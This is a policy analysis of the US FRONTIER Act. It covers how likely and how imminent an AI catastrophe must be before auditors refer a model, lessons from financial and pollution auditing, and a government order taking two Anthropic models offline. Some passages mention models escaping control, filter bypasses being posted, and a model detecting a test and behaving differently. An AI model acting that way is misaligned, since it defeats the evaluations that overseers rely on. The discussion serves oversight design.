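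Most early opposition was to the draft's preemption clause, which would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. On June 16, more than 200 state legislators, including 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans, wrote to Congress asking it to remove the clause, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

The sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23. *Congress moves at tech pace*, another LessWrong post, describes it as the core of the draft without the sections on the workforce, cybersecurity and research. The bill has three tiers of developer instead of two, and it adds the emergency order. The 72-hour referral exists so that the Secretary can consider such an order, so its present form must also date from July.

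The sponsors also narrowed preemption to outside auditing, incident reporting and disclosure about catastrophic risk. States could still regulate how businesses use AI and protect children from it. In a release that Capitol Releases reproduced, Trahan said she had worked with Public Knowledge, a consumer group that criticised the draft, to address its concerns. She also welcomed the group's support for the bill.

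The changes were less favorable to auditors. According to DLA Piper, the draft would have protected employees and independent contractors from retaliation if they reported breaches of federal law on AI. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill has no such section and would leave whistleblowers with nowhere to report a violation. The bill therefore gives no new protection to an engineer who tips off an IVO, even though the IVO has a duty to refer.

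Preemption would also no longer expire after three years. It covers the three main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws. The ban on state rules would apply as soon as the bill became law, but the federal channel for incident reports could take 180 days to open and the compliance audits a year to begin. In the meantime, a developer whose weights had been stolen might not have to tell any regulator. A court could avoid this gap by interpreting the ban on "new substantive obligations" to exclude laws already in force, but the bill also forbids states to "enforce" such obligations, which suggests that the ban covers existing laws too.

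The ban covers obligations on developers, so a state might still be able to require auditors to report dangers. Developers would probably challenge such a law, arguing that it indirectly regulates their audits.

### The November revisions and the end of the session

Rep. Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, a Democratic sponsor of the bill, wanted a committee to amend and vote on it in September. He also wanted to add rules on containing models after an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face, Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. On September 16, Trahan and Rep. Don Beyer led a bipartisan appeal to House leaders to act on AI immediately. A day later, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. LegiScan lists the FRONTIER Act (H.R.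 9925) with the Energy and Commerce Committee, and the House has also referred it to the Science, Space, and Technology Committee.

On November 19 Trahan released a section-by-section summary of what she called her updated FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, according to the copy of her announcement at Targeted News Service. The summary can show which duties she wants to change, but the full text is needed to tell whether the update fixes the two weaknesses above, because they depend on the words "determines" and "may". The revisions don't change H.R. 9925 unless a committee or the House adopts them.

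On the same day, Rep. Sara Jacobs's office announced a competing plan in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Beyer, Trahan's partner in the September appeal, is one of the plan's three sponsors.

Very little time is left for either in this Congress, which ends on January 3, 2027. Any bill that has not passed both chambers by then lapses. Unless Congress acts in December, a sponsor will have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act under a new number, and Trahan's revisions are more likely to shape that bill than this one.

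## How likely and how near must a catastrophe be before it is reported?

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act all define how large a catastrophe must be, but not how likely. The FRONTIER Act also requires the danger to be "imminent", which has more than one meaning in American law. An auditor with a worrying test result would have to decide for itself what "imminent" means and how likely the catastrophe must be. It would also have to apply nearly the same test that the Commerce Secretary would use to shut the model down, although a warning is far less disruptive than a shutdown and should require much weaker evidence.

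### How large, and caused by what

The size of the harm is the clearest part of the test. The California law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the same figures for harm as the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the U.S. House of Representatives bill.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| People killed or seriously injured | More than 50 | More than 50 | More than 50 |
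| Property damage | Over $1 billion, ignoring falls in share value | Over $1 billion, ignoring falls in share value | Over $1 billion, ignoring falls in share value |
| Help with weapons | "Expert-level" help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | Same as California | Help that is "not publicly available" with any of those or a cyber weapon |
| Other conduct covered | A cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; escape from control | Same as California | Same as California |
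| Minimum probability | None | None | None |

The threshold of 50 people has no scientific basis. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed a version with a threshold of 100, which had fallen to 50 by the time of its later analysis, *SB 53*. The harm must also come from a single incident, so a model that helped 500 poisoners kill one person each would probably not meet the test, despite contributing to ten times as many deaths as the threshold.

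The model must "materially contribute" to the harm, but it need not be the main cause. None of the texts includes a way to measure a contribution. The natural measure is how much harder the attack would have been without the model. All three exclude information that people can find in similar form from sources other than AI models, so a developer can't excuse its model because a rival's gives the same answer. The FRONTIER Act is slightly less clear on this point because its weapons clause covers only help that is "not publicly available", and a developer could argue that a rival's released model had already made the help available.

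The risk must also be "foreseeable and material". This excludes pure speculation but doesn't set a minimum probability. In securities law, the Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that whether an uncertain event is material depends on both its probability and its size. If courts took the same approach here, a 0.1% chance of a million deaths could be material when a 0.1% chance of 51 injuries was not. That seems sensible, but two honest auditors could still disagree about any case between those two.

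### Benefits against risks

The bill's definitions mention probability once. A model has "acceptable" safeguards if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and magnitude of each. The IVO's duty to refer a model depends partly on this test.

The comparison is odd because it sets all the benefits of a model against its risk. Suppose a model will bring $50 billion in benefits and has a 10% chance of causing a $10 billion disaster, an average loss of $1 billion. The benefits easily outweigh the risk, so the safeguards appear acceptable even if a $1 million fix would remove the danger completely. The bill therefore lets developers leave more danger in place when their models are more useful. An auditor should instead ask whether the next safeguard is worth its cost.

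It also requires auditors to make a judgment they have no special skill in. A firm that knows how to test whether a model can help make nerve agents may not know how much the model is worth to hospitals and software companies, and the developer will have a high estimate ready.

### What makes a danger imminent

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". Taken literally, this definition hardly narrows anything, because a catastrophic risk is only a chance of disaster, and any such risk that exists today is "present". Judges generally avoid readings that make a word pointless, so they would probably look at how other laws use "imminent".

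Mine safety law has one of the stricter tests for imminent danger. The Mine Act (as published by GovInfo) defines it as a condition that could reasonably be expected to kill or seriously harm someone "before such condition or practice can be abated". An inspector, who may order miners out of a dangerous area without a prior hearing, therefore has to compare how soon someone could be hurt with how long the problem would take to fix.

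In *Secretary of Labor v. Utah Power & Light Company* (1991), the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission reviewed an inspector's order removing two 20-ton vehicles with large blind spots from a mine. In one test, the driver could not see a miner for about 24 feet as the miner walked beside the vehicle. The vehicles had been in about 15 accidents in five years, though nobody had missed work through injury. The Commission overturned the order. It held that such an order required an "impending" threat, with a reasonable potential to cause death or serious injury within a short time, but that inspectors did not have to calculate the "percentage of probability that an accident will happen".

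The Commission also decided that the tests couldn't prove an imminent danger on their own because they ignored working conditions. By then the company had fitted brighter lights and required smaller vehicles to give way. A developer could similarly argue that a test an auditor ran with the safety filter off ignored the conditions in which the model operates.

Even in mining, people disagree about what "imminent danger" means. The Commission acknowledged that several courts had refused to limit it to immediate dangers. The National Law Review's *Imminent Danger Rulings Reveal Divergent Opinions Among Mine Safety Commissioners* describes an order over methane in a roof cavity, where the inspector's decision depended on a nearby vehicle that could have ignited the gas. Eiter, Hrica and Willmer (2018) interviewed nine mine safety professionals for *Imminent Danger* and found that they had procedures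 for responding to an imminent danger but no systematic method for recognising one. Most of the orders the researchers studied involved a single missed precaution, such as working at a height without fall protection, which is easier to see than almost any danger from AI would be.

Under hazardous waste law, whether a threat exists matters more than when it will do harm. KFC Western, which owned a restaurant in Los Angeles, spent $211,000 removing soil contaminated with petroleum and later sued the land's previous owners. The law allowed suits over waste that "may present an imminent and substantial endangerment". In *Meghrig et al. v. KFC Western, Inc* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the company because the soil was already gone. The Court explained that the threat had to be "present now", although its effects might come later. Lower courts have since adopted this standard, according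 to Beveridge & Diamond (2018), an environmental law firm.

The bill's wording fits both readings, since "impending" is the Commission's word and "present" is closer to *Meghrig*. But the waste law includes the word "may", which lowers the standard, and the bill does not. A mine order also resembles an emergency order more closely, because both can interrupt a business before it has a hearing. Courts might therefore prefer the mining reading when a developer challenges an order.

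### A dangerous model that nobody has misused

Suppose that, as far as anyone knows, nobody has misused the nerve agent model from the earlier example.

| Situation | Mining reading | *Meghrig* reading |
|---|---|---|
| Three trusted researchers have access, and the weights are secure | Not imminent | Probably not; the capability exists, but nobody who would misuse it can reach it |
| The public has access, and the filter has blocked every attempt | Probably not imminent | Arguable; the threat exists if the filter is likely to fail |
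| Someone has posted a way around the filter | Imminent if serious harm could come before the developer closes the gap | Imminent |
| A thief has copied the weights | Arguable; nobody can undo the theft, but an attack may be years away | Imminent |
| The developer has closed the gap, and the logs show that nobody used it | Not imminent | Not imminent; the danger has passed |

Whether the posted bypass poses an imminent danger depends on what the developer has to fix. If the developer only has to close the gap that the bypass exploits, the danger is not imminent, because that might take two days, whereas making the weapon could take a year. But if the problem is that a stranger now has the missing step, the developer may never be able to fix it, because closing the gap doesn't take the instructions back from someone who already has them.

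The deadline for reporting should be the last moment when someone can still prevent the harm. This fits the Mine Act's definition quite well, but not the Commission's requirement that the harm come within a short time. Under this deadline, a danger can be urgent even when the attack is a long way off.

### When is a warning worth its cost?

A simple rule shows how likely a disaster has to be. Let *p* be the probability of the disaster if nobody acts, *L* the loss that action would avert and *C* the cost of acting. Doing nothing costs *p* × *L* on average, and acting costs *C*. Acting is therefore worthwhile when

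*p* > *C* / *L*.

Judge Learned Hand used much the same comparison for negligence in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). To apply it here with invented figures, suppose a report costs $5 million in staff time, legal work and disruption, and a suspension costs the developer and its customers $1 billion.

| Loss averted | Report if probability exceeds | Suspend if probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|
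| $1 billion | 0.5% | 100% |
| $10 billion | 0.05% | 10% |
| $1 trillion | 0.0005% | 0.1% |

In each row, the probability that justifies a report is one two-hundredth of the probability that justifies a suspension. Both thresholds fall as the possible loss rises, which is a good reason for Congress not to write a single percentage into the law. A suspension this expensive would never be worthwhile to prevent the bill's minimum of $1 billion in damage, but it might be worthwhile to prevent a fairly unlikely pandemic.

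The rule also explains why time matters. Suppose the developer needs a month to repair a fault that has a 12% chance of causing a $10 billion disaster over a year. If the risk is spread evenly, a month's suspension removes only about one percentage point of it, which reduces expected losses by about $100 million. That is many times the cost of a report, but far less than the $1 billion cost of the suspension. If a bypass is already circulating and most of the danger falls within the month, the suspension may well prevent more expected losses than it costs.

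The rule makes the doubtful assumptions that deaths can be treated as a sum of money and that acting prevents the whole loss. If a suspension would prevent only half of a $10 billion loss, the threshold for suspension doubles to 20%. If officials would act on only one valid warning in four, the threshold for a report rises from 0.05% to 0.2%. The rule also becomes unreliable when the possible loss is enormous. For a $100 trillion loss, the threshold for suspension is 0.001%, which no existing test can distinguish from a probability ten times smaller.

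### What one bad test result proves

An auditor starts with a rough estimate of the danger and revises it after each test. Suppose 1% of models are dangerous, meaning they would cause a $10 billion disaster if nobody acted. A test flags 90% of the dangerous models (its sensitivity) and 5% of the safe ones (its false-positive rate).

Of 10,000 such models, 100 are dangerous and the test flags 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 safe models. Although the test sounds very accurate, only 90 of the 585 flagged models, or about 15%, are dangerous, because safe models are so much more common.

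Given the costs above, a 15% chance that the model is dangerous barely justifies a suspension. If the false-positive rate were 10%, that chance would fall to about 8%, below the threshold. If only one model in a thousand were dangerous, it would be under 2%. Nobody knows these rates for real frontier models, so a single test result is a poor basis for a $1 billion decision.

A second test helps a lot if its errors are independent of the first test's. In that case, another positive result raises the probability from 15% to about 77%, and a negative one lowers it to about 2%. A second team that used the same prompts would repeat many of the first team's mistakes, so the improvement might be much smaller.

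| Among 10,000 models | Act after one positive test | Wait for two positive tests |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models caught | 90 | 81 |
| Dangerous models missed | 10 | 19 |
| False alarms | 495 | about 25 |

There are far fewer than 10,000 frontier models in the world, but only the proportions matter here. If auditors had to wait for a second positive test before reporting, they would avoid about 470 false reports, saving about $2.4 billion, but miss nine more disasters, which would cost $90 billion. If the government waited for a second positive test before suspending a model, it would avoid about $470 billion in needless suspensions, and the nine extra disasters would still cost $90 billion. It therefore makes sense for auditors to report after one positive test and for the government usually to wait for two before suspending a model.

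On these figures, however, immediate suspension becomes better than waiting for the second test if roughly half of the real disasters would happen before the result came back.

If auditors applied the rule too literally, they would report every model, because even a model that passed the test would have about a 0.1% chance of being dangerous, which is above the 0.05% threshold. Officials would learn nothing from receiving the same report about every model. A report can avert a loss only by changing what somebody does, so the duty to report should depend on new evidence as well as on the level of risk.

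### Capability thresholds as a substitute for probability

In their frameworks, developers mostly use capability thresholds, such as whether a model can give a novice serious help with a biological weapon, instead of estimating the probability of a disaster. SB 53 requires large developers to describe such thresholds. The FRONTIER Act calls them "risk thresholds", although developers would use them to decide whether a model "has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk".

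A model's capabilities are easier to test than the risk it poses, but they are only part of that risk. The safety standard that Ziosi and colleagues mainly follow defines risk by both the probability and the severity of harm. They found that new safety practices for frontier AI often fit poorly with established risk management. Assessments of capability and risk can also differ widely. When METR reviewed Anthropic's July models, it thought they might have crossed an early warning threshold but agreed that the catastrophic risk was low.

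An auditor would have to estimate the probability of several further steps to get from a model's capability to the probability of a catastrophe. For example, if a model supplies the nerve agent step in 8% of attempts, as one did in 4 of 50, a user has about a 90% chance of getting it at least once in 28 independent attempts. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that a capable group tries this year, a 50% chance that it gets past the safeguards, and a 5% chance that, with the missing step, it carries out an attack that kills more than 50 people. Multiplying all four probabilities gives about 0.2%. For a $10 billion loss, this is above the threshold for a report but far below the threshold for a suspension that costs $1 billion.

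The least certain number in that chain is the chance that somebody tries, because the auditor has little evidence about it. An intelligence agency might have a lot. If the agency knew that a group was already trying, the overall estimate would rise from 0.2% to about 2%. That would justify a narrower order with a 1% threshold, such as blocking certain chemistry answers at a cost of $100 million. An auditor that waits until it is sure about the whole chain may therefore be withholding the one fact the government lacks.

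Test results are uncertain, and a pass is weaker evidence of safety than it appears to be. If a model succeeds in 4 of 50 attempts, its true success rate could be between about 2% and 19%. Even if it fails all 50, the rate could still be nearly 6%, which matters if millions of people can use the model. Testers may also lack the skill to draw out a capability, or the model may detect the test and behave differently.

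### Should the auditor and the Secretary apply one standard?

The bill sets nearly the same standard for IVOs and the Secretary, but the IVOs' is harder to meet. An IVO must conclude both that the safeguards are inadequate and that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary needs to find only the imminent risk, and can issue a provisional order on a "preliminary determination" of it. An IVO could therefore decide that a model's benefits outweighed its danger and have no duty to refer it, even though the Secretary would have grounds to suspend it.

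The sponsors may not have intended the benefits test to apply to the duty to refer. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, describes that duty as depending on imminent catastrophic risk alone. Removing the benefits test from the referral would make the text match that description.

One argument for keeping the rest of the standard the same is that officials will take a referral more seriously if auditors send one only when they believe an emergency order is justified. Auditors can put lesser worries in the IVO's regular and supplemental reports, which don't require an imminent danger. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill, also counts it as a strength that the Commerce Department would intervene only when a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

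That last point is a good argument for a high bar on orders, but it doesn't require an equally high bar on warnings. A warning leaves the model running and lets the government order a second test or check its own intelligence. The supplemental report partly substitutes for a warning, but it can take a week and goes to the Under Secretary, who cannot issue an order.

Congress could borrow the word "may" from the waste law and require an IVO to refer a model when new evidence shows that it "may" present an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would still have to find that the model does present such a risk before issuing a final order. Auditors would send more false alarms, but most would take up a few days of officials' time, and the Secretary could dismiss the weak ones.

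The bill would also need to protect auditors who raise those false alarms in good faith. It makes licensed IVOs immune from most claims over a catastrophic risk that materialises. That immunity might not cover a developer's lawsuit over a costly suspension prompted by an IVO's mistaken warning, because no risk would have materialised. The legal duty to refer would give the IVO a defence, but an explicit immunity for good-faith referrals would protect it much better.

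## Do auditors report on the clients who pay them?

An auditor that warns the government about a client may lose that client and scare off others. Since 1996 the auditors of US public companies have had to report certain illegal acts to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which has received only about five reports a year. In a randomised trial in India, pollution auditors became much more honest once factories could no longer choose or pay them. The FRONTIER Act would let each developer choose its own IVO.

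### Section 10A, step by step

Congress added Section 10A to the Securities Exchange Act in 1995. It covers illegal acts that an auditor comes across while checking a company's accounts. GAO's *Securities Exchange Act* (2003), a review that a member of Congress had requested, describes the procedure:

1. The auditor sees signs of an illegal act. It tells the company's management and makes sure that the board or its audit committee knows.
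2. The auditor judges whether the act has a material effect on the accounts and whether senior managers have dealt with it properly and in time.
3. If the effect is material, the managers have not acted, and the auditor expects to resign or to depart from its standard report as a result, it reports these conclusions to the board.
4. The company has one business day to notify the SEC and send the auditor a copy of the notice.
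5. If no copy arrives, the auditor has one more business day to send its own report to the SEC. It can resign, but it must still send the report.

If the board receives the auditor's conclusions on a Monday, the SEC should hear from the company by Tuesday or from the auditor by Wednesday. But the first three steps have no fixed deadline, so an auditor could spend months deciding whether the managers' response was good enough. The IVO's 72-hour limit has the same weakness.

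*15 USC 78j1* bars private suits against an auditor over any finding, conclusion or statement in such a report. The SEC can still punish an auditor that fails to make a required report.

### About five reports a year

When auditors did report, they were often right. GAO counted 29 reports between 1996 and mid-May 2003. The SEC had taken action against eight of the companies, was still investigating ten, and had closed the other eleven cases without formal action, sometimes because the company had fixed the problem or gone out of business.

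The rate has hardly changed since. The SEC's *PRA10A-1 Supporting Statement 2025* (2025) gives an average of about five reports a year over 29 years, or roughly 145 in all. An earlier SEC filing, *Supporting Statement for the Paperwork Reduction Act Information Collection Submission*, gave the same average for the first 15 years.

Five reports a year is very few for a country with thousands of public companies. According to GAO, the SEC handled about 600 enforcement cases in one year, and nearly 140 of them (about 23%) involved accounting or auditing. Auditors were then sending about seven reports a year, or one for every twenty accounting or auditing cases. Rep. John Dingell, who had requested the review, called the numbers "abysmal" in a letter from the archive of the House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats (2003).

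The accountants' professional body gave an explanation more favorable to auditors, saying that companies usually fix the problems their auditors raise. The SEC also believes the duty gives auditors leverage over managers. Auditors would never need to send a report if the threat of one always worked.

The count can't show who is right, because five reports a year could mean that companies fix most problems, that auditors miss them, or that auditors notice them and ignore them. To tell these apart, someone would have to count the illegal acts that auditors raised privately with managers and find out how each case ended.

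Some evidence suggests that auditors do fail to report their clients. By May 2003 the SEC had brought seven cases against auditors for failing to report, about one for every four reports it had received. Five of the auditors accepted suspensions of one to ten years. *Remarks to the Council of Institutional Investors Informal Accounting and Auditing Group*, a 2010 speech from the PCAOB, which regulates auditors, said that Enron, WorldCom and several other companies collapsed "without any real warning from auditors". Section 10A reports are confidential, though, so the public might not have known about a warning.

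Clients have good reason to want their auditors to stay silent. FindLaw's *Greater Use of SEC Enforcement Tool Against Accounting Firms Has Important Consequences* notes that an SEC investigation can lower a company's share price and attract lawsuits before anyone files charges. The risk to an auditor who stays silent looks modest. Francine McKenna (2012), who writes about the audit industry, asked the SEC for its cases against auditors for failing to report between January 2007 and September 2011, a period that includes the financial crisis. The SEC found none in its records and refused to give her the number of reports for each year.

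Congress could avoid that secrecy in AI by requiring a yearly public report on the number of IVO referrals and their outcomes. The FRONTIER Act exempts IVOs' assessment reports from freedom-of-information requests, and GAO's yearly review of the IVO market would not have to cover how often IVOs had warned anyone.

### Britain and the European Union ask for less certainty

British regulators closed the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) in July 1991 after its auditor, Price Waterhouse, reported an enormous fraud to the Bank of England. At the time, British law allowed a bank's auditor to warn the regulator but did not require it to. In 1992, an inquiry led by Lord Justice Bingham recommended making this a duty, and the government did so in 1994.

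Today the auditor of a British financial firm must tell the regulator if it reasonably believes that the firm may have broken the rules in a way that may matter to the regulator's decisions, or may not be able to stay in business. Article 12 of EU Regulation 537/2014 imposes a similar duty on auditors of listed companies, as well as those of banks and insurers.

| | Section 10A | British duty | EU Article 12 | FRONTIER Act referral |
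|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor reports | A material illegal act that managers have not put right | A possible serious breach of the rules, or doubt about the firm's survival | Information that may lead to a material breach, or to doubt about the company's survival | Inadequate safeguards that pose an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Must the client have a chance to act first? | Yes | No | No | No |
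| Deadline | One business day for the company, then one for the auditor | No fixed number of days | "Promptly" | 72 hours after the IVO's determination |
| Protection for an auditor that reports | No private suits over the report | No breach of duty if it acts in good faith and with reasonable belief | No breach of confidentiality if it acts in good faith | None specific to referrals |

The British and EU duties are better templates for AI than Section 10A because they cover dangers that involve no crime. They also use the word "may", as the hazardous waste law does.

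But a low threshold doesn't guarantee that auditors and regulators will talk. In 2011 a House of Lords committee complained that bank auditors and regulators had hardly met in the period before the financial crisis, and called this a dereliction of duty on both sides. Auditors also can't report what they haven't discovered. EY approved the accounts of the German payments company Wirecard for years, with Article 12 in force for much of that time, before €1.9 billion of the company's cash turned out to be missing in 2020.

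### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on how to make auditors honest comes from a two-year trial in Gujarat, India, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the state regulator (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Plants there with a high potential to pollute must hire a private auditor to measure their emissions three times a year.

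The existing system had strict rules. An auditor could lose its certification for a false report and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose about half of them at random for a new system with four parts:

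- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat checks. The least accurate quarter earned 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half earned 52,500.

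Near the end of the second year, engineers also checked a sample of plants under the old system. They found that auditors had been inventing results just good enough to pass. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a dangerous kind of air pollution, but the engineers found that 59% did.

| Share of particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors | Engineers |
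|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that share by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more violations at the plants under the new one, so the improvement came from how the system treated auditors, not from better firms signing up for it.

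Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, almost entirely because water pollution fell. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of this difference, and the drop shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings.

The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts, so the share of readings within the limit barely changed. These plants had the most to fear from honest audits because the regulator usually threatened to close a plant or cut off its power if it exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but rarely did so if the excess was under 50%. Similarly, honest IVOs would probably do little to make developers more careful if the Commerce Secretary tended to ignore referrals.

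Duflo and colleagues could not tell how much each of the four parts contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that pay mattered. They also argue that the parts depend on one another. Without checks, an auditor can take a higher fee and keep cheating, and if plants choose their auditors, auditors can still win business by being known as lenient.

### Repeating an AI test

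Repeat checks would be harder for AI than for pollution. The developer would have to preserve the exact version of the model that the first team tested, along with its filters and settings. Honest teams would also get different results by chance. If a model supplies a dangerous answer in 8% of attempts, a second team has about an 8% chance of seeing it at most once in 50 attempts. It would be unfair to punish the first team for seeing it four times.

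Paying auditors for accuracy could work for test results but not for the judgement that a catastrophe is imminent, because nobody can go back a week later and measure how imminent it was. An IVO could therefore earn a bonus when a second team reproduced its test results, whether or not it had referred the model.

Commerce could order repeat checks under the FRONTIER Act, because the Under Secretary's power to demand new assessments includes ones that "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. But the House bill doesn't require these checks, and an IVO that expected a check only after a scandal would have little reason to fear it. If Commerce picked one in five findings at random and had a different IVO recheck them, the arrangement would be much closer to the Gujarat system.

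### Who should choose the evaluator?

The bill relies mainly on licensing to keep IVOs independent. Commerce could license only organisations that had shown they were independent of the AI industry, and it would have to write rules on conflicts of interest. IVOs would disclose their sources of funding and audit their own staff and leaders for ties to the industry.

That will be difficult to show if developers provide most of the organisation's income. Only a handful of companies are large enough to need an IVO, so losing one client could ruin an IVO. The bill bans financial interests between compliance auditors and developers, as well as fees that depend on the audit's result, but it leaves both matters to Commerce's rules for IVOs. It also doesn't stop a developer from replacing its IVO after a referral.

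Brundage and colleagues recommend limits on how much an auditor can depend on one client, cooling-off periods, and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the US accounting regulator. Commerce could put the first two into its licensing rules. But a limit on income from one client might be impractical at first, because a new IVO will usually have only one client.

A proposal of November 2026 goes further and would have the government assign evaluators to developers, so evaluators would no longer win clients by being known as lenient. But assignment was only one of the four changes made in Gujarat, and an assigned evaluator could still go easy on a developer that might later hire its staff or pay it for other work.

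Assignment also has drawbacks. A random draw could send a team of cyber specialists to a developer whose models mainly posed biological risks, and the developer would have no say in which outsiders saw its secrets. An evaluator that depended on Commerce for its next assignment might hesitate to tell Congress that Commerce had ignored a warning. Officials could also use assignments to punish a company they disliked.

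Commerce could avoid most of this by choosing at random from a short list of IVOs with the right skills and letting the developer object to one for a stated security reason. The assignment should last several years. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer terms when an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, and a frontier developer's business surely takes longer to learn than a textile plant's.

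### Silence and needless alarms

Some invented figures show why an IVO might keep quiet. Suppose it expects $20 million in future profit from a developer and thinks a referral has a 50% chance of ending the contract. The referral then costs it $10 million on average. Suppose also that if it says nothing, there is a 2% chance that someone finds out and it loses its licence, along with $60 million in profit from all its clients. Saying nothing then costs it $1.2 million on average, which is far less than the referral.

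An additional, independent 20% chance that a repeat check exposes the omission would raise the average cost of silence to about $13 million, making the referral cheaper. Assignment would instead lower the cost of the referral. If the developer can't drop the IVO, a referral costs the IVO almost nothing, and even a 2% chance of exposure is enough for it to make one.

The same changes can also lead to needless referrals. If an IVO loses nothing by referring a safe model but could lose its licence by missing a dangerous one, it will refer doubtful cases to protect itself.

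The bill's licensing rules push IVOs in this direction. Commerce would have to revoke an IVO's licence if a model the IVO had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, even if the IVO had done careful work. The IVO could keep its licence only by showing that it had identified the problem in a report and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. A cautious IVO would therefore list every weakness it could think of. Having to recommend an adequate fix limits this a little, because a vague list of worries would not save the licence.

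A fairer rule would require the IVO to work as carefully as a competent auditor would. The IVO would then have less reason to fill its reports with remote possibilities, and Commerce could still remove an IVO that was negligent.

Commerce might also be reluctant to use its power. If there were only three IVOs, closing one could leave a developer with no auditor. Accounting may have a similar problem. Kedia, Khan and Rajgopal (2018) studied SEC enforcement from 1996 to 2009 and found that the SEC was significantly less likely to name the biggest audit firms as defendants, even after allowing for how serious the violation was. They mention mild enforcement as only one possible explanation. Thomson Reuters' *Legal challenges hamper SEC, PCAOB enforcement against auditors* reported that the SEC started only seven actions in 2024, the fewest since at least 2018.

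### The case for and against immunity

If a catastrophe happened, the bill's immunity for licensed IVOs would stop almost all victims from suing the IVO that had assessed the model. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from a law that protects the makers of pandemic vaccines, and an IVO that followed its legal obligations cannot be guilty of it.

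The exception covers only death and injury. If an IVO deliberately hid a flaw and the result was a cyberattack that cost businesses $50 billion but hurt nobody, those businesses could not recover any of the money from the IVO. The IVO could still lose its licence, and prosecutors could charge it with lying to the government.

The case for some protection from liability is strong. Suppose an IVO earns $5 million a year from a developer and has a 0.1% chance each year of having to pay for a $10 billion disaster. Its expected liability is $10 million a year, twice its fee, and no insurer is likely to cover the full $10 billion. Competent organisations might refuse the work, leaving it to firms with no assets to lose. Any competent organisations that accepted it would have another reason to send needless alarms.

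On the other hand, victims' lawsuits could punish carelessness that Commerce had missed or chosen to overlook. The experience of accountants gives some reason to worry about losing that check, because the law that created Section 10A also made auditors harder to sue. *The Changing Landscape of Auditors' Liability* (Honigsberg, Rajgopal and Srinivasan, 2020) found that shareholders have since brought fewer suits against auditors and courts have dismissed more of them, and that better auditing alone could not explain the decline. This doesn't prove that auditors became careless, but carelessness is probably less risky for them than it used to be.

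Congress could cap an IVO's liability for negligence at, say, ten times its annual fee from the developer, or $50 million in the example. A careful IVO with a 0.1% chance of paying that much in a year would face an expected cost of $50,000, and could insure against the risk. A careless IVO with a 5% chance would face an expected cost of $2.5 million, half its fee. Because $50 million would cover only 0.5% of the damage from a $10 billion disaster, the developer or the government would still have to pay most of the compensation.

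Unlike Section 10A, which protects auditors from liability for what they report, the FRONTIER Act mainly protects IVOs when they miss something. Full immunity makes more sense for an honest warning than for a missed danger, because the Secretary can check a warning before acting on it, but not a danger the IVO never mentioned.

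## What happened when the US government forced two models offline?

On June 12, 2026, an order from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every user. Fable 5 returned on July 1. The finding behind the order reportedly came from Amazon, which had no legal duty to report it. Officials acted under export law about a day after hearing of the finding, and no court has decided whether that law covers a model that people use over the internet.

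### Before the order

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable was for general use and had filters to block dangerous hacking requests. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, who use it to find and fix software flaws.

A source close to Anthropic said the company had notified the government of the upcoming release several times and heard no objection, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic also says it had explicit approval.

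Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already poor. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over military uses of its models. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported that the administration threatened the company with export controls in late May or early June because a foreign organisation with alleged ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) adds that officials had approved a list of 111 Mythos users before Anthropic told them it had added about 50 more. A source close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a telecoms company's access when the government asked.

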